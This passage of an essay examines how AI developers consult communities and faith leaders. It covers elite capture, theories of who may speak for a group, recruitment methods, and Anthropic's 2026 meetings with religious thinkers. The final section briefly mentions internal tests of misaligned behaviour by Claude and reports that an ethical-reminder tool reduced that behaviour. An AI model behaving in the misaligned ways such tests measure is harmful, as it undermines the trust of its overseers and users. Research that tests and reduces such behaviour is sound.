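A more optimistic view is that capture depends on controlling who takes part, and that AI developers can often keep local elites from having that control. A headman who controls the invitations to a village meeting cannot choose the members of a panel drawn at random from the whole population, and he cannot easily pressure them if he does not know who they are. Supporters of panels add that a random sample can reflect the range of opinion in a community, including opinions that its official bodies would prefer not to mention.

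Questioning people directly can also reveal disagreement that a list of shared principles would hide. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset from a survey of 1,500 people in many countries about what they want from AI. It found that almost everyone wants truthfulness, but people disagree about what makes something true. They also disagree openly about safety restrictions and whether a chatbot should seem human. A council asked for its five main principles would probably have listed truthfulness without mentioning these disagreements.

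Large numbers of people will take part in a consultation without a leader's encouragement. Before the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025, thousands of citizens contributed to an online consultation on its agenda. But Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* reports that this and similar projects stayed on the margins of the summit. Reaching people directly did not give these projects much influence over it.

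Going around leaders also introduces problems. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded experiments in collective decisions about model behaviour. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), these ran into biased selection of participants, frequent shifts in public opinion and difficulty combining views on polarising issues. Volunteers for an online panel on AI are unlikely to be typical of their community. Someone a developer reaches privately may still repeat a leader's opinion, either because they agree with it or because they are used to depending on that leader.

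Developers may not use the direct route often, either. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Although 28 percent said their system affected the general public, only 4 percent had involved the public in developing it. *To be truly participative* states that every major AI lab now runs some form of public consultation. These could both be right, because the survey covered AI workers in many industries and a few large labs may behave differently from the rest. The case for panels therefore better describes what developers could do than what most of them do now.

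### Why developer control may matter more than local elites

Other critics think both these views focus on the wrong elite. Even a company that chooses its participants fairly still writes the questions and decides which answers to use. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* calls this "private, unaccountable sovereignty", because a few labs define truth and proper behaviour for people worldwide. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* describes the crisis as "corporate capture of governance processes" and argues that communities need continuing, legally backed control over systems that keep changing after release.

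*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI companies, supports this view. It draws on interviews with nine people who worked at commercial AI labs and three outside experts, conducted between September 2022 and January 2023. The method interviewees mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public. The study concluded that the labs' scattered efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect. Staff lacked time and training, and nobody was clearly responsible for the work. Companies also had little incentive to publish what they did, partly because their methods might count as trade secrets.

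One interviewee from a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. They also described colleagues who treated a conversation with "some Black people" as proof that a product was fair. Both accounts come from a single employee, the sample was small, and the interviews took place before most of today's consultations on chatbots. But many of the interviewees had a known interest in participation, so the average lab was probably doing less participatory work than theirs.

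The review by Delgado and colleagues found a similar pattern in 80 projects, mostly published research projects. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of them, and one interviewee's approach was to "just talk to some of your friends". Participants helped to shape the user interface in every project, but only eight projects let them comment on how the model worked, such as its data or goal, and only eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once.

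None of the 80 projects let participants decide against using AI, but this may partly reflect how the papers were selected. Delgado and colleagues searched for papers describing the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed any project that a community stopped at the outset. The other figures do not have this problem, but they are only indirect evidence about value setting because they concern tools such as robots and prediction systems more than the values of a general chatbot.

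The survey by Kallina and colleagues suggests that commercial motives remained strong after the early interviews. When asked who decided which outsiders to involve, 44 percent of respondents named the development team, 35 percent named senior executives and 35 percent named the legal team. Only 14 percent named someone responsible for ethics. The researchers also interviewed ten respondents, none of whom described users or other affected people helping to set a system's objectives. One interviewee reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much like the instruction in the earlier study. The researchers found 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, so the survey is weak evidence about the companies with the most powerful models.

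### Whether consultation distracts from a bigger question

Two critics in the Associated Press report object to the subject of these consultations. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, said that companies' approaches to faith leaders were "at best" a distraction and at worst diverted attention "from things that really matter". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that companies treat building the technology as a given and ask only how to make it good. Baker thinks people should ask whether to build it at all.

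Baker is right that a consultation on how a chatbot should discuss divorce excludes that question unless the company adds it to the agenda, and the company has little reason to do so. Chowdhury's claim about attention is harder to assess. Religious groups can campaign against a company while advising it, and some had formed their own views before any company approached them. In 2023, for example, the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution calling for Christians to shape AI instead of just reacting to it.

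In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that real control would include the power to refuse a system before anyone develops it. They defend this against the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that participation is expensive, slow and liable to produce worse decisions. He accepts these drawbacks where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a cooperative system, but he thinks AI does none of these things in a new way. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI when hospitals, banks and courts all use it. Their reply is more convincing for a court's risk score than for a chatbot that a person chooses to open, though people have less choice about chatbots as employers and public services adopt them too.

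Maas and Moreno Inglés prefer representative groups to having everyone take part in every decision, but such groups bring back the problem of gatekeepers. If a group could veto a product, a place in it would be worth far more than a seat at a roundtable, so companies and local leaders would both have reason to fill it with their supporters. Reducing developer control can therefore increase the risk of elite capture.

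### Whether a limited consultation is better than none

Many people who run consultations know that the process is limited but still defend it. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" might mean two hours of someone's time, but that this was still better than nothing. Outsiders can tell a developer things it did not know, even if they have no vote. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended a meeting at Anthropic, told the Associated Press that the company engaged with religion more rigorously than others she had talked to. Her account is evidence that staff listened, but it does not show whether they changed anything.

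Participation can change a system when organisers design the process to allow it. Mushkani and colleagues describe WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm for allocating donations. In a test on past data, the algorithm sent more to organisations serving places with high poverty and poor access to food than human staff had. The participants also said they trusted the process more. But they worked on one decision for one service, while a general chatbot has to handle thousands of different decisions.

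The same paper describes how consultation might grow. People start as consumers who can do little more than fill in a feedback form. A company may then agree to regular channels for communities to influence its plans. Later, a law might require community audits or create councils with some authority over how organisations use AI. In the final stage, communities would own training data through trusts and oversee the systems built on it. Most of these steps need organised communities or legislation, so a company's consultation is unlikely to develop this way by itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* found that major AI companies had explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them.

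Delgado and colleagues argue that some consultation is not always better than none. A consultation can exploit its participants, reinforce the power of those who already dominate a community, or take the place of a more serious effort. These harms seem most likely when a company presents a brief conversation as a community's consent. A developer that reports speaking to nine people for two hours, and what they said, gives other community members a chance to disagree.

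### What each view predicts

If gatekeepers are the main problem, an organisation's answers will resemble its leaders' opinions more than its members'. The gap between the answers and members' opinions should be widest where a single organisation speaks for the whole community. A developer could check by privately asking a random sample of members the same questions.

If panels and lotteries solve the problem, the gap should nearly disappear when a developer recruits members directly, even in communities with powerful leaders. If a large gap remained despite random selection and private answers, that would count against this view.

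If developer control matters most, changing the participants will hardly change the final document. The company will adopt suggestions that suit its plans and drop those that would cost it money or delay a release, whoever made them. Testing this would require a record of what the company intended before the consultation began.

Each prediction could hold for a different consultation or a different stage of the same one. The evidence for developer control is currently the most direct. Communities now have so little formal power over models that their leaders have little to capture. Elite capture will matter more as developers give communities' answers more weight, and it could already matter where a company takes its wording on a topic from one organisation.

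### Questions for rating a planned consultation

To judge the risk of elite capture, an organiser can ask:

- What will participants gain besides being heard, and would a rival organisation want it?
- Are leaders likely to disagree with members on this particular question?
- Can members find out who spoke for them and what that person said?
- How many people does each speaker stand for, and who else claims to speak for them?
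- Can the developer reach members privately without a leader's help, and whom would it miss?

To judge developer control, the organiser can ask:

- Can participants add questions, including whether the company should build the product at all?
- Will the company publish what it did with each answer and explain why it rejected some?
- Can anyone make the company keep its promises? IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, recommends enforceable agreements between companies and communities, but warns that their success depends on how much bargaining power a community has.

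## Deciding who may speak for a group

An organiser has to decide who belongs to a community before deciding who can speak for it, and the first decision often determines the second. Suppose an AI developer wants to know how a chatbot should talk about Islam with people in Britain. If the community is British believers, the obvious people to consult are imams and national bodies such as the Muslim Council of Britain. If it is the residents of a mostly Muslim district, the obvious people are local councillors, some of whom may not be Muslim. If it is people who speak Bengali at home, the obvious people are probably teachers and broadcasters. If it is everyone whom a bad answer could hurt, the community also includes people who have left the faith, and they may have no leaders.

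### Who counts as the group

Some groups exist only because outsiders see them as groups. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, gives the example of people who "look Muslim". Prejudiced strangers and security policies put these people in one category, though they may have nothing in common except a wish to get out of it. Other groups share interests but don't know it. Gig workers, for instance, may not think of themselves as a group until somebody organises them, so a developer that starts by looking for leaders will probably miss them.

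Would-be leaders also help to define the group. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that anyone who offers to speak for people must first describe them, and that the description is always selective. In his scheme, a *maker* presents a *subject* to an *audience* as standing for an *object*, which is an image of a real *referent*. For example, a national religious council (the maker) might present its president (the subject) to an AI company (the audience) as the voice of devout, traditional families (the object). The referent is the actual membership, which includes people who attend services only twice a year. If the company accepts the president as spokesman, it has probably accepted the council's picture of the members too.

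People can reject a claim about what they think if they get to see it. In Britain's 2005 election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and Saward notes that the result did not support this portrayal. When a religious council describes members of its faith to a company in private, those members have no chance to dispute the description.

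Developers can also define a group by a shared problem instead of a shared identity. Young wants to start with the people a system is most likely to harm. She acknowledges that they will not represent everyone, but claims they will suggest specific changes that also protect others. Citizens' assemblies come from a different tradition, which is mainly concerned with how anyone can justify deciding for the public, so they draw a random sample of the whole population. Each approach can be right for different questions. A national sample can help decide how a chatbot should generally respond when someone mentions divorce, because that matters to almost everybody. But it might include none of the few people most affected by what the chatbot tells a woman whose husband refuses her a religious divorce.

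### Information, votes and consent

The authority a speaker needs depends on what the organiser wants from them. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, distinguishes two jobs of a representative assembly. One is deliberation, in which members try to understand an issue. This requires at least one person who can speak for each group that has something to add. The other is aggregation, in which members vote to settle conflicts between interests. Each interest should then have votes in proportion to the number of people who share it.

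Critics had asked why left-handers and redheads do not need their own representatives if some other groups do. Mansbridge answers that left-handers should have a voice in decisions about the design of surgical instruments, and votes wherever their interests conflict with other people's. By the same reasoning, a hospice chaplain in an AI consultation can tell a developer a good deal about how dying people talk about God, but has no special knowledge of what percentage of believers would want a chatbot to pray with them.

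Consent requires more authority than either of these. Salkin argues that only a spokesperson authorised by the group has the power to make concessions for it. Her main example is Booker T. Washington, who spoke to Black and white southerners at an exposition in Atlanta in 1895. He told them that "the agitation of questions of social equality is the extremest folly" and pledged Black Americans' patient help to the white South. No election or formal procedure had given him this role. If Black Americans had not authorised him in some other way, his speech could change what white listeners believed about them, but by Salkin's reasoning it could not commit Black Americans to anything.

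W. E. B. Du Bois repeatedly criticised Washington's leadership, but he did not think Black Americans could do without spokesmen. As Salkin recounts, Du Bois argued that if educated people did not lead, "half-trained demagogues" would. An organiser who distrusts a community's leaders faces the same difficulty, because refusing to recognise any spokesperson usually leaves the position to whoever talks loudest.

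A developer that consults an unauthorised leader may learn a lot, but it cannot say that the community agreed. Even an authorised leader can agree on the community's behalf only to what the authorisation covers.

Indigenous peoples have an especially strong claim to decide who speaks for them. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises their right to take part in decisions through representatives they choose by their own procedures. An organiser who instead invites the most cooperative elder breaks this rule, even if the elder is wise. Mansbridge (2023), in *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited*, accepts that members of a group should always represent it where a treaty reserves that role for them and does not violate human rights. She would worry if a dominant group made the same demand in the name of "blood", so the argument depends on the treaty and on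 a history of injustice.

Letting a people use its own procedures does not help much when two councils each claim to be following them. An outsider who recognises one council influences who leads. The organiser can listen to both, but should not treat either council's agreement as consent until the people concerned have settled which one speaks for them.

### Election and other authorisation

A group authorises someone by giving them the right to speak for it. Election is the most familiar method, but a congregation can also appoint a delegate, and a clan can choose one by custom. The advantage of an election is that outsiders can check who was entitled to vote, how many did and when the next vote is due.

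Winning an election gives a leader authority to speak only for the electorate. In 2015 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented himself as the emissary of the entire Jewish people while opposing a nuclear agreement with Iran. Israeli elections had put him in office, but Jews in other countries had no vote in them. Salkin quotes the essayist David Harris Gershon, who objected that 52 percent of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy with Iran. Netanyahu had the strongest formal credentials, but he disagreed on this question with about half of the largest Jewish community outside Israel.

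An election also reveals little about what voters think. Montanaro points out in *Who Elected Oxfam?* that a voter has a single vote to judge a party's whole platform. The members of a mosque association may have chosen its chair to repair the roof and run the weekend school. They have given the chair a right to speak for the association, but the chair may know no better than anyone else what the members want from a chatbot.

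### Accountability without elections

Accountability is a group's power to question, correct or remove the person who speaks for it. Many influential spokespeople are not formally accountable. In 2000, after protesters had disrupted world trade talks in Seattle, *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" It complained that unelected campaign groups were telling elected governments what the world's poor needed.

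Montanaro takes seriously the question of whether people and organisations may speak for a group that did not elect them. She calls them "self-appointed representatives" and includes Martin Luther King, the singer Bono and the Muslim Council of Britain among them. They can speak for people whom elections serve badly, such as those affected by a foreign government's decisions. She also thinks that a group can sometimes authorise them and hold them to account without an election. But their donors may have more power over them than the people they claim to represent do. For example, a religious charity that depends on three wealthy families has to answer to those families, but not to the worshippers.

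A speaker's good conduct can partly make up for the lack of formal controls. Salkin argues that people who speak for oppressed groups have a duty to consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. An organiser can check most of this fairly quickly by asking when the speaker last consulted members, whether members have seen what the speaker plans to say, and whether anyone has criticised the speaker publicly and kept their position. But a spokesperson who consults members voluntarily can stop doing so, and members without a vote can do little about it.

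Even a conscientious organisation can neglect its poorer members. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a major American civil rights organisation, concentrated on voting and on dignified treatment in public places. Outsiders widely took it to speak for Black southerners in general, but its priorities suited middle-class people better than sharecroppers. The historian Barbara Ransby, whom Salkin quotes, observed that many destitute sharecroppers could barely have afforded a bus fare even after the buses were desegregated.

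Members may also go easy on a leader because the leader is one of them. A Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that Black voters were so loyal to Black incumbents that they gave their performance little scrutiny. Mansbridge expects this problem to ease as more candidates from the group compete and voters can compare them. By the time Clarence Thomas was nominated to the Supreme Court, the NAACP, a leading Black civil rights organisation, was willing to oppose a Black nominee. Until a community has a choice of leaders, an organiser should be cautious about treating its loyalty as approval. In Sierra Leone, for example, the respect people express for chiefs seems partly to reflect a lack of rivals.

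### Shared experience

Another reason to let someone speak for a group is that they share its members' life experiences. Political theorists call this descriptive representation. Mansbridge defends it only under certain conditions, two of which concern the quality of discussion. Shared experience helps when a history of domination has left a group distrustful of outsiders, because people who have been through similar things communicate more easily. It also helps when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning nobody has yet worked out what the group wants on an issue. Her other two conditions apply where people have doubted a group's ability to rule, or where past discrimination has weakened its attachment to the political system.

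Some evidence supports the point about communication. Mansbridge cites US research which found that Black constituents were more likely to contact Black representatives, and that Black representatives were more likely to answer Black citizens' requests for help, even from outside their districts.

Uncrystallised interests should be common in AI consultations. Few communities, for example, have a settled view on whether a chatbot may imitate a dead parent's voice. A bereaved member may recognise a problem that no official policy mentions and that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about.

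Shared experience does not guarantee that someone will act for the group. In the early 1970s New Hampshire had more women in its legislature than any other American state. The state paid legislators $200 a year, which tended to attract older homemakers with little interest in a political career. Most of them did not see themselves as representing women, according to research that Mansbridge describes. Montanaro argues, citing some evidence, that community members may care less about whether a representative resembles them than about whether the representative talks to them and gets results.

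Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback of descriptive representation is essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some basic nature. It encourages outsiders to assume that any one woman can speak for all women. Feminist organisations that appealed to "sisterhood", for example, mostly described the concerns of white middle-class women.

Inviting several members of a group reduces this problem. Although one person can in theory bring a perspective into a discussion, Mansbridge argues that people from a disadvantaged group may not voice an unpopular opinion until there are several of them, and that they can develop new ideas by talking to one another. Members of a group also disagree, as she shows by contrasting two Black members of Congress, William Gray and George Crockett. Gray, who chaired the House Budget Committee, did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's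 alternative budget, while Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa. Having both men in Congress represented Black Americans better than having only one would have.

### When outsiders speak

A harder problem is whether outsiders should ever speak for a group. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it can be right to speak for people less privileged than oneself. One of Alcoff's opening cases is the Canadian author Anne Cameron, who wrote first-person accounts of Native Canadian women's lives. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers told her that her books were disempowering Native authors and asked her to make way for them, which she agreed to do.

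Stepping aside made sense in Cameron's case because Native authors were there and wanted the space. Stepping aside is harder for an AI developer. In a passage that Saward quotes, Alcoff argues that speaking *about* people also represents their needs, their situation and "who they are". A chatbot that answers questions about a religion presents a picture of its followers whether or not the company has consulted any of them. If the company consults no one, its staff and training data supply that picture.

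Sometimes an outsider is the better choice. Salkin lists five situations in which a group might reasonably have a non-member speak for it: members cannot get into the meeting, speaking would burden them too much, the audience would not believe them, they ask for an outsider, or speaking would expose them to serious harm. The risk of serious harm is likely to matter in religious consultations. A gay man in a strict congregation may have a lot to tell a developer about how a chatbot should respond to someone like him, but he could lose his family by saying it under his own name. A counsellor who works with such men can report what they say, as long as the organiser does not treat the report as the men's consent.

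### Who is already in the room

The philosopher Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, criticises the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. A freelance journalist offered him a story she had abandoned because she did not know what it was like to be Black. The story involved a poor, segregated neighbourhood, and Táíwò had not grown up in one either. His parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, he had taken advanced classes at school, and he was a professor.

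He argues that the offer came to him because of these advantages. If he had grown up in the kind of neighbourhood Helen had in mind, they would probably never have been talking. Immigration rules, schools and employers all filter people before they reach a newsroom or a conference table. Those who get through differ systematically from the people they are then asked to represent. About 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, he writes, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Deferring to someone from the first group as a voice for the second therefore gives more influence to a person who already has some, which is a form of elite capture.

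One objection to excluding a group's more privileged members is that nobody may be left to speak for it. If a company decides that a Black professor is too privileged to speak about poverty, a poor person does not automatically take the professor's place, and the remaining participants will probably know even less about it. Members in powerful institutions may also have been ignored or talked down to there, so inviting them to speak can still be worthwhile.

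Táíwò accepts much of this. He says that deference is often an improvement on what came before, and may be the best anyone can do if the people in the room and the room's power stay the same. But he objects that these are the last things we should hold fixed. He would focus on building new rooms and making them accountable to people currently outside.

His argument is more persuasive for AI consultations than in many other settings, because the developer organising a consultation chooses whom to invite. Helen could hardly have changed how American journalism worked to find a better source. A company with a budget and several months can look for people who did not go to university, hold the meeting in their language and pay them for their time. Until it does, it should treat the professor as one informed person and not give his opinion extra weight because of his identity.

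### Expertise in a subject or a tradition

Experts can know things about a group's situation that its members do not. The contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, is a good test of how much authority this gives them, because official experts and residents disagreed. Soon after the city changed its water source in 2014, residents reported that their water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had about fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. According to Táíwò, the agency doctored a report by leaving out two contaminated samples, which kept the reported lead level within federal limits.

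The residents were right that something was wrong, but they could not measure lead themselves. They recruited outside scientists with laboratories, handed out sample kits to their neighbours and proved the official report false. Many of the residents were African American, as was the emergency manager who oversaw the change of water source, but this shared identity did not help them much.

Salkin thinks that an expert who speaks for a group does not have to defer to it on everything. But she makes an exception for oppressed groups whose oppressors claimed they could not govern themselves. In her view, a non-member who overrules such a group repeats the insult that it cannot govern itself, so there is a strong presumption against speaking for it without deferring to its members. To overcome the presumption, the expert needs the group's authorisation and must be in active conversation with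 its members.

Knowing what a tradition teaches is different from knowing how its members live. A scholar of Islamic law can tell a developer which schools of law permit a certain kind of loan, and can answer that question better than a survey of a thousand believers. The same scholar may know much less about how families who need a mortgage decide what to do. An organiser should therefore separate the two kinds of question and not assume that the same person can answer both.

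### Acceptance by an audience

People often become a group's informal representatives simply because an audience treats them as such, which Salkin calls "audience conferral". The audience might attribute their words to the group, treat them as a credible source on what it wants, rely on their account of it, or invite them to stand in for it. This can happen without the audience intending it. If a woman complains to the city council about her own blocked drain and the councillors take her to be speaking for her street, she becomes its informal representative.

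A developer that asks a pastor what Baptists think makes him their spokesman for the purposes of its own decisions, rather than discovering that he already was one. Booker T. Washington gained his standing as a spokesman in much the same way, from the exposition's organisers, a former governor of Georgia, President Theodore Roosevelt and even W. E. B. Du Bois, who opposed him.

People may also be treated as speaking for a group against their will. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, argue that members of subordinated groups can find this hard to escape, because listeners may keep treating them as the group's voice however firmly they deny having any authority. The risk is particularly high at companies that have employees represent their own demographic groups. A Hindu engineer who comments on a chatbot's answer about cremation may later find the comment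 recorded in the project notes as a "Hindu perspective".

When powerful people accept someone as a group's spokesperson, that is weak evidence that the group does too. Leaders of the world's richest countries received Bono as a voice for poor Africans, and Montanaro credits him with contributing to their promise to double funding for African countries. But the journalist George Monbiot, whom Salkin quotes, heard a wide range of activists complain that world leaders did not invite the poor because they had Bono. Any number of people can speak informally for a group, but an audience's attention is limited, and one well-known spokesperson can take up most of it.

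Salkin proposes that before treating someone as a group's spokesperson, an audience should have concluded that the person knows enough, is willing to take the role, and has the group's authorisation or would have it if members had the chance to give it. The audience must also have answered any standing reason against using that person. She acknowledges that these conditions are hard to meet.

For a company, the weakest part of this test is the words "would have", because the company can easily imagine that members would approve of a spokesperson it finds pleasant to work with. It would be better to tell members who is speaking for them and what that person said, then see whether they object. Saward argues that people can always answer a claim to represent them with some version of "who are you to tell me what I want?"

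### Why religion does not fit these tests neatly

All these tests are easier to apply to some religions than to others. An organiser looking for elected leaders will find them more easily in denominations that keep membership rolls and hold synods. One looking for experts will favour faiths with central texts and people trained to interpret them. In a tradition that consists mostly of household rituals, the most knowledgeable person may be a grandmother who has no title and has never written the rituals down.

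Webb Keane, who warned against extracting moral principles from religion, traces the mistake to a similar bias. "There's a very conventional way of thinking of religion as a rule book," he says in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026). He connects this idea with religions of scripture, which in practice mostly means Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Scholars have argued against this view for decades because it separates principles from the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways believers live.

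Inviting more faiths does not answer this objection. ABC News acknowledges that the companies' meetings have been diverse, but a company can still ask speakers from fifteen traditions a question that suits only three of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. To calculate an average, a company needs each tradition's view in a comparable form, such as a position on euthanasia or lying. Members of a faith that teaches mainly through ritual and relationships have to translate its teachings into positions before they can contribute, and those most willing to do this may not be typical members.

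Keane's objection has limits. Believers do ask chatbots about rules, and someone who wants to know whether a medicine breaks a fast needs an answer. Jews, Christians and Muslims also have many customs that appear in no scripture. The objection is strongest against a consultation that asks only for principles. An organiser can learn about practice by asking people what they did the last time a relative died or a daughter married outside the faith. Ordinary members can answer these questions at least as well as their leaders, which makes the choice of speaker less important.

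### A bishop, an association and a dissenter

Suppose a developer wants to know how a chatbot should talk about marriage and divorce with the 40,000 Catholics of a diocese. Three people offer to speak for them. The first is the bishop, whom the pope appointed. The second is the president of a lay association with 6,000 members, who won 900 of the 1,500 votes cast in its election. The third is a divorced schoolteacher whose podcast criticises the bishop and has 25,000 subscribers.

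No fixed set of weights, such as half for the bishop and a quarter for each of the other two, would suit every question. The bishop may deserve almost all the weight on one question and very little on another.

If the developer wants to know what the Church teaches about remarriage, the bishop's answer should normally settle the matter. His office gives him authority to teach, and the schoolteacher's popularity does not affect the doctrine. The organiser should still check the bishop's answer with a canon lawyer, since a bishop can misstate a rule or present his own opinion as one.

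If the developer wants to know what Catholics in the diocese would like a chatbot to say to someone considering divorce, none of the three can answer for them. Members did not choose the bishop and cannot remove him, so his office is not evidence of their opinions. The association's president has authorisation only from the association. Her 900 votes came from about 2 percent of the diocese's Catholics, and the campaign may have been about school fees. The podcast's subscribers could live anywhere, and some may listen because they disagree. All three can suggest what members think, but the organiser should treat this as guesswork and check it by asking members privately.

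All three should take part in a discussion of what the chatbot might get wrong, and the schoolteacher may be the most useful. She has been through a divorce in the diocese and has probably heard from many listeners who have too. She would be just as useful with fifty subscribers, because the value of her contribution does not depend on how many people agree with her. But she is one divorced Catholic, and the organiser should also invite others, including someone who regrets divorcing, someone who stayed in an unhappy marriage because of their faith, and people who left the Church over its teaching on divorce. None of the three claimants represents those who left, and the developer excluded them when it defined the group as the diocese's Catholics.

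Finally, the developer may want to announce that the Catholic community approves of its chatbot. The bishop can say that an answer states the doctrine correctly. The association can endorse it on behalf of its 6,000 members if its rules allow this, preferably after a vote on the actual text. The schoolteacher can endorse it for herself. Nobody in this example can consent for all 40,000, so the developer should name the people who approved and say exactly what they approved.

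## Finding participants: leaders, organisations, referrals or lottery

Once a developer has decided whose views it needs, it has to find participants. It can approach leaders and ask them for more names, work through organisations, recruit a panel or focus group, or select people by lottery. Phoning a few well-known figures costs almost nothing, while a lottery can require many thousands of letters. But the cheap methods rely on somebody's contacts, which gives that person a say in who takes part.

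### Leaders and referrals at Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have relied mostly on direct approaches and referrals when it began consulting religious and philosophical thinkers. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, the company said it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 groups to learn how people form good character. It hoped the talks might influence Claude's constitution, the values it trains into the model and the behaviours it tests. It said it was not trying to align Claude with any one tradition.

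An early meeting took place at the company's San Francisco headquarters on 30 and 31 March 2026. According to a Washington Post report that Beliefnet (2026) reprinted, about 15 Christians from churches, universities and business attended, and the programme included a private dinner with senior researchers. The attendees discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or might harm themselves, and whether the model could be a "child of God".

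Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies, was invited by email. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for suggested names, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in* (Bryan, 2026) reports that Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest, had already contributed to revisions of the constitution. In AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, Cootsona writes that several of the fourteen other scholars at the meeting were from his organisation, and he calls Green one of its experts.

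Referrals tend to produce a group like this because people suggest names they know. McGuire was a technology executive before his ordination, and his parish and Green's university are both in Silicon Valley. People with this background can explain theology to engineers, so a short meeting with them is probably much more productive. But people are unlikely to suggest a pastor in a farming town who has never written about AI, even if half her congregation asks a chatbot about their marriages.

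When a company finds participants through referrals, a gatekeeper asked for five names can leave out a rival or a critic, and the company may never learn that the person exists. An organiser can make this harder by asking several unconnected people for names, and asking each to suggest someone they disagree with.

Anthropic brought together a wider range of traditions in April. Scientific American lists Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church, and *The Coming Flood* (Kadous, 2026) also mentions Buddhists, Muslims and people who did not fit a single tradition. The company also approached some people individually. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Anthropic contacted Swami Sarvapriyananda, who leads the Vedanta Society of New York. He then visited San Francisco twice to meet different groups.

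Of eight participants who have spoken publicly about these meetings, two lead religious communities. McGuire runs a parish and Sarvapriyananda leads his society. The others include academics, the director of AI and Faith and a venture capitalist. Participants who stayed silent may hold higher office, but religious officials seem to have had less influence than the phrase "faith leaders" suggests. This lowers the risk that a bishop's opinion will be taken for the view of his whole diocese. It also means that the company heard mainly from educated people with an interest in technology, who may also differ from ordinary believers.

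The terms of attendance probably narrowed the group further. Kadous received no payment for two days in April, only parking, meals and small gifts such as notebooks and a mug. The March meeting took up a Monday afternoon and all of Tuesday. A professor can often count such a trip as work, but a hospital cleaner who leads a prayer group would probably lose wages.

Participants also agreed to the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cootsona took this to mean that he could not say who else was there. The rule may have encouraged candour. One participant, who spoke to the Post anonymously, described senior staff becoming visibly emotional and disagreeing about whether they might owe Claude a moral duty. But under this rule, a Baptist can learn which Baptists advised the company only if those advisers identify themselves.

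### What the participants thought of the meetings

All four participants who spoke to the Post believed that the staff sincerely wanted help. Green said that some of the Christians at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, since it was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. He also told Scientific American that some sessions were "a little bit more awkward" than others, and that participants did not always know what would happen next. DZ Kalman, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was more hopeful. In a passage quoted in the center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026), he imagined Silicon Valley no longer seeing religious wisdom as "niche and divisive".

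Kadous criticised the constitution more specifically as Western and focused on the individual, with little about community or faith. It did not mention concepts such as Ubuntu, an African idea of community, or the Ummah, the worldwide community of Muslims. He also thought Anthropic had missed a chance to learn from religions' methods for building character. A referral can therefore bring in a critic, at least when the company invites people from outside its usual circle.

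Participants also gave the company advice that was hard to combine. Staff told the March group about a discussion of how Claude should respond to someone in despair. A Catholic had suggested reminding the person that they are a child of God, while a Buddhist thinker had said the problem is attachment and people have no soul. Someone suggested training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how. Inviting more traditions makes such conflicts easier to see, but someone at the company still has to settle them.

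Many participants have reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Cootsona hopes he and his organisation's experts will continue the conversation. Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, wrote warmly about the April meeting in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026) and told fellow investors that it showed where "the real opportunity (and challenge) lies". Their praise may be sincere, but Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, is right to suggest judging companies by what they do instead of trying to work out their intentions.

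Anthropic reports that a discussion it held with scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. The company then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions, and when experiments built the tool into its decision process, it showed markedly less misaligned behaviour on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

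This is good evidence that inviting knowledgeable people can produce useful ideas. The scholars did not have to represent anyone, because the company could test the idea directly.

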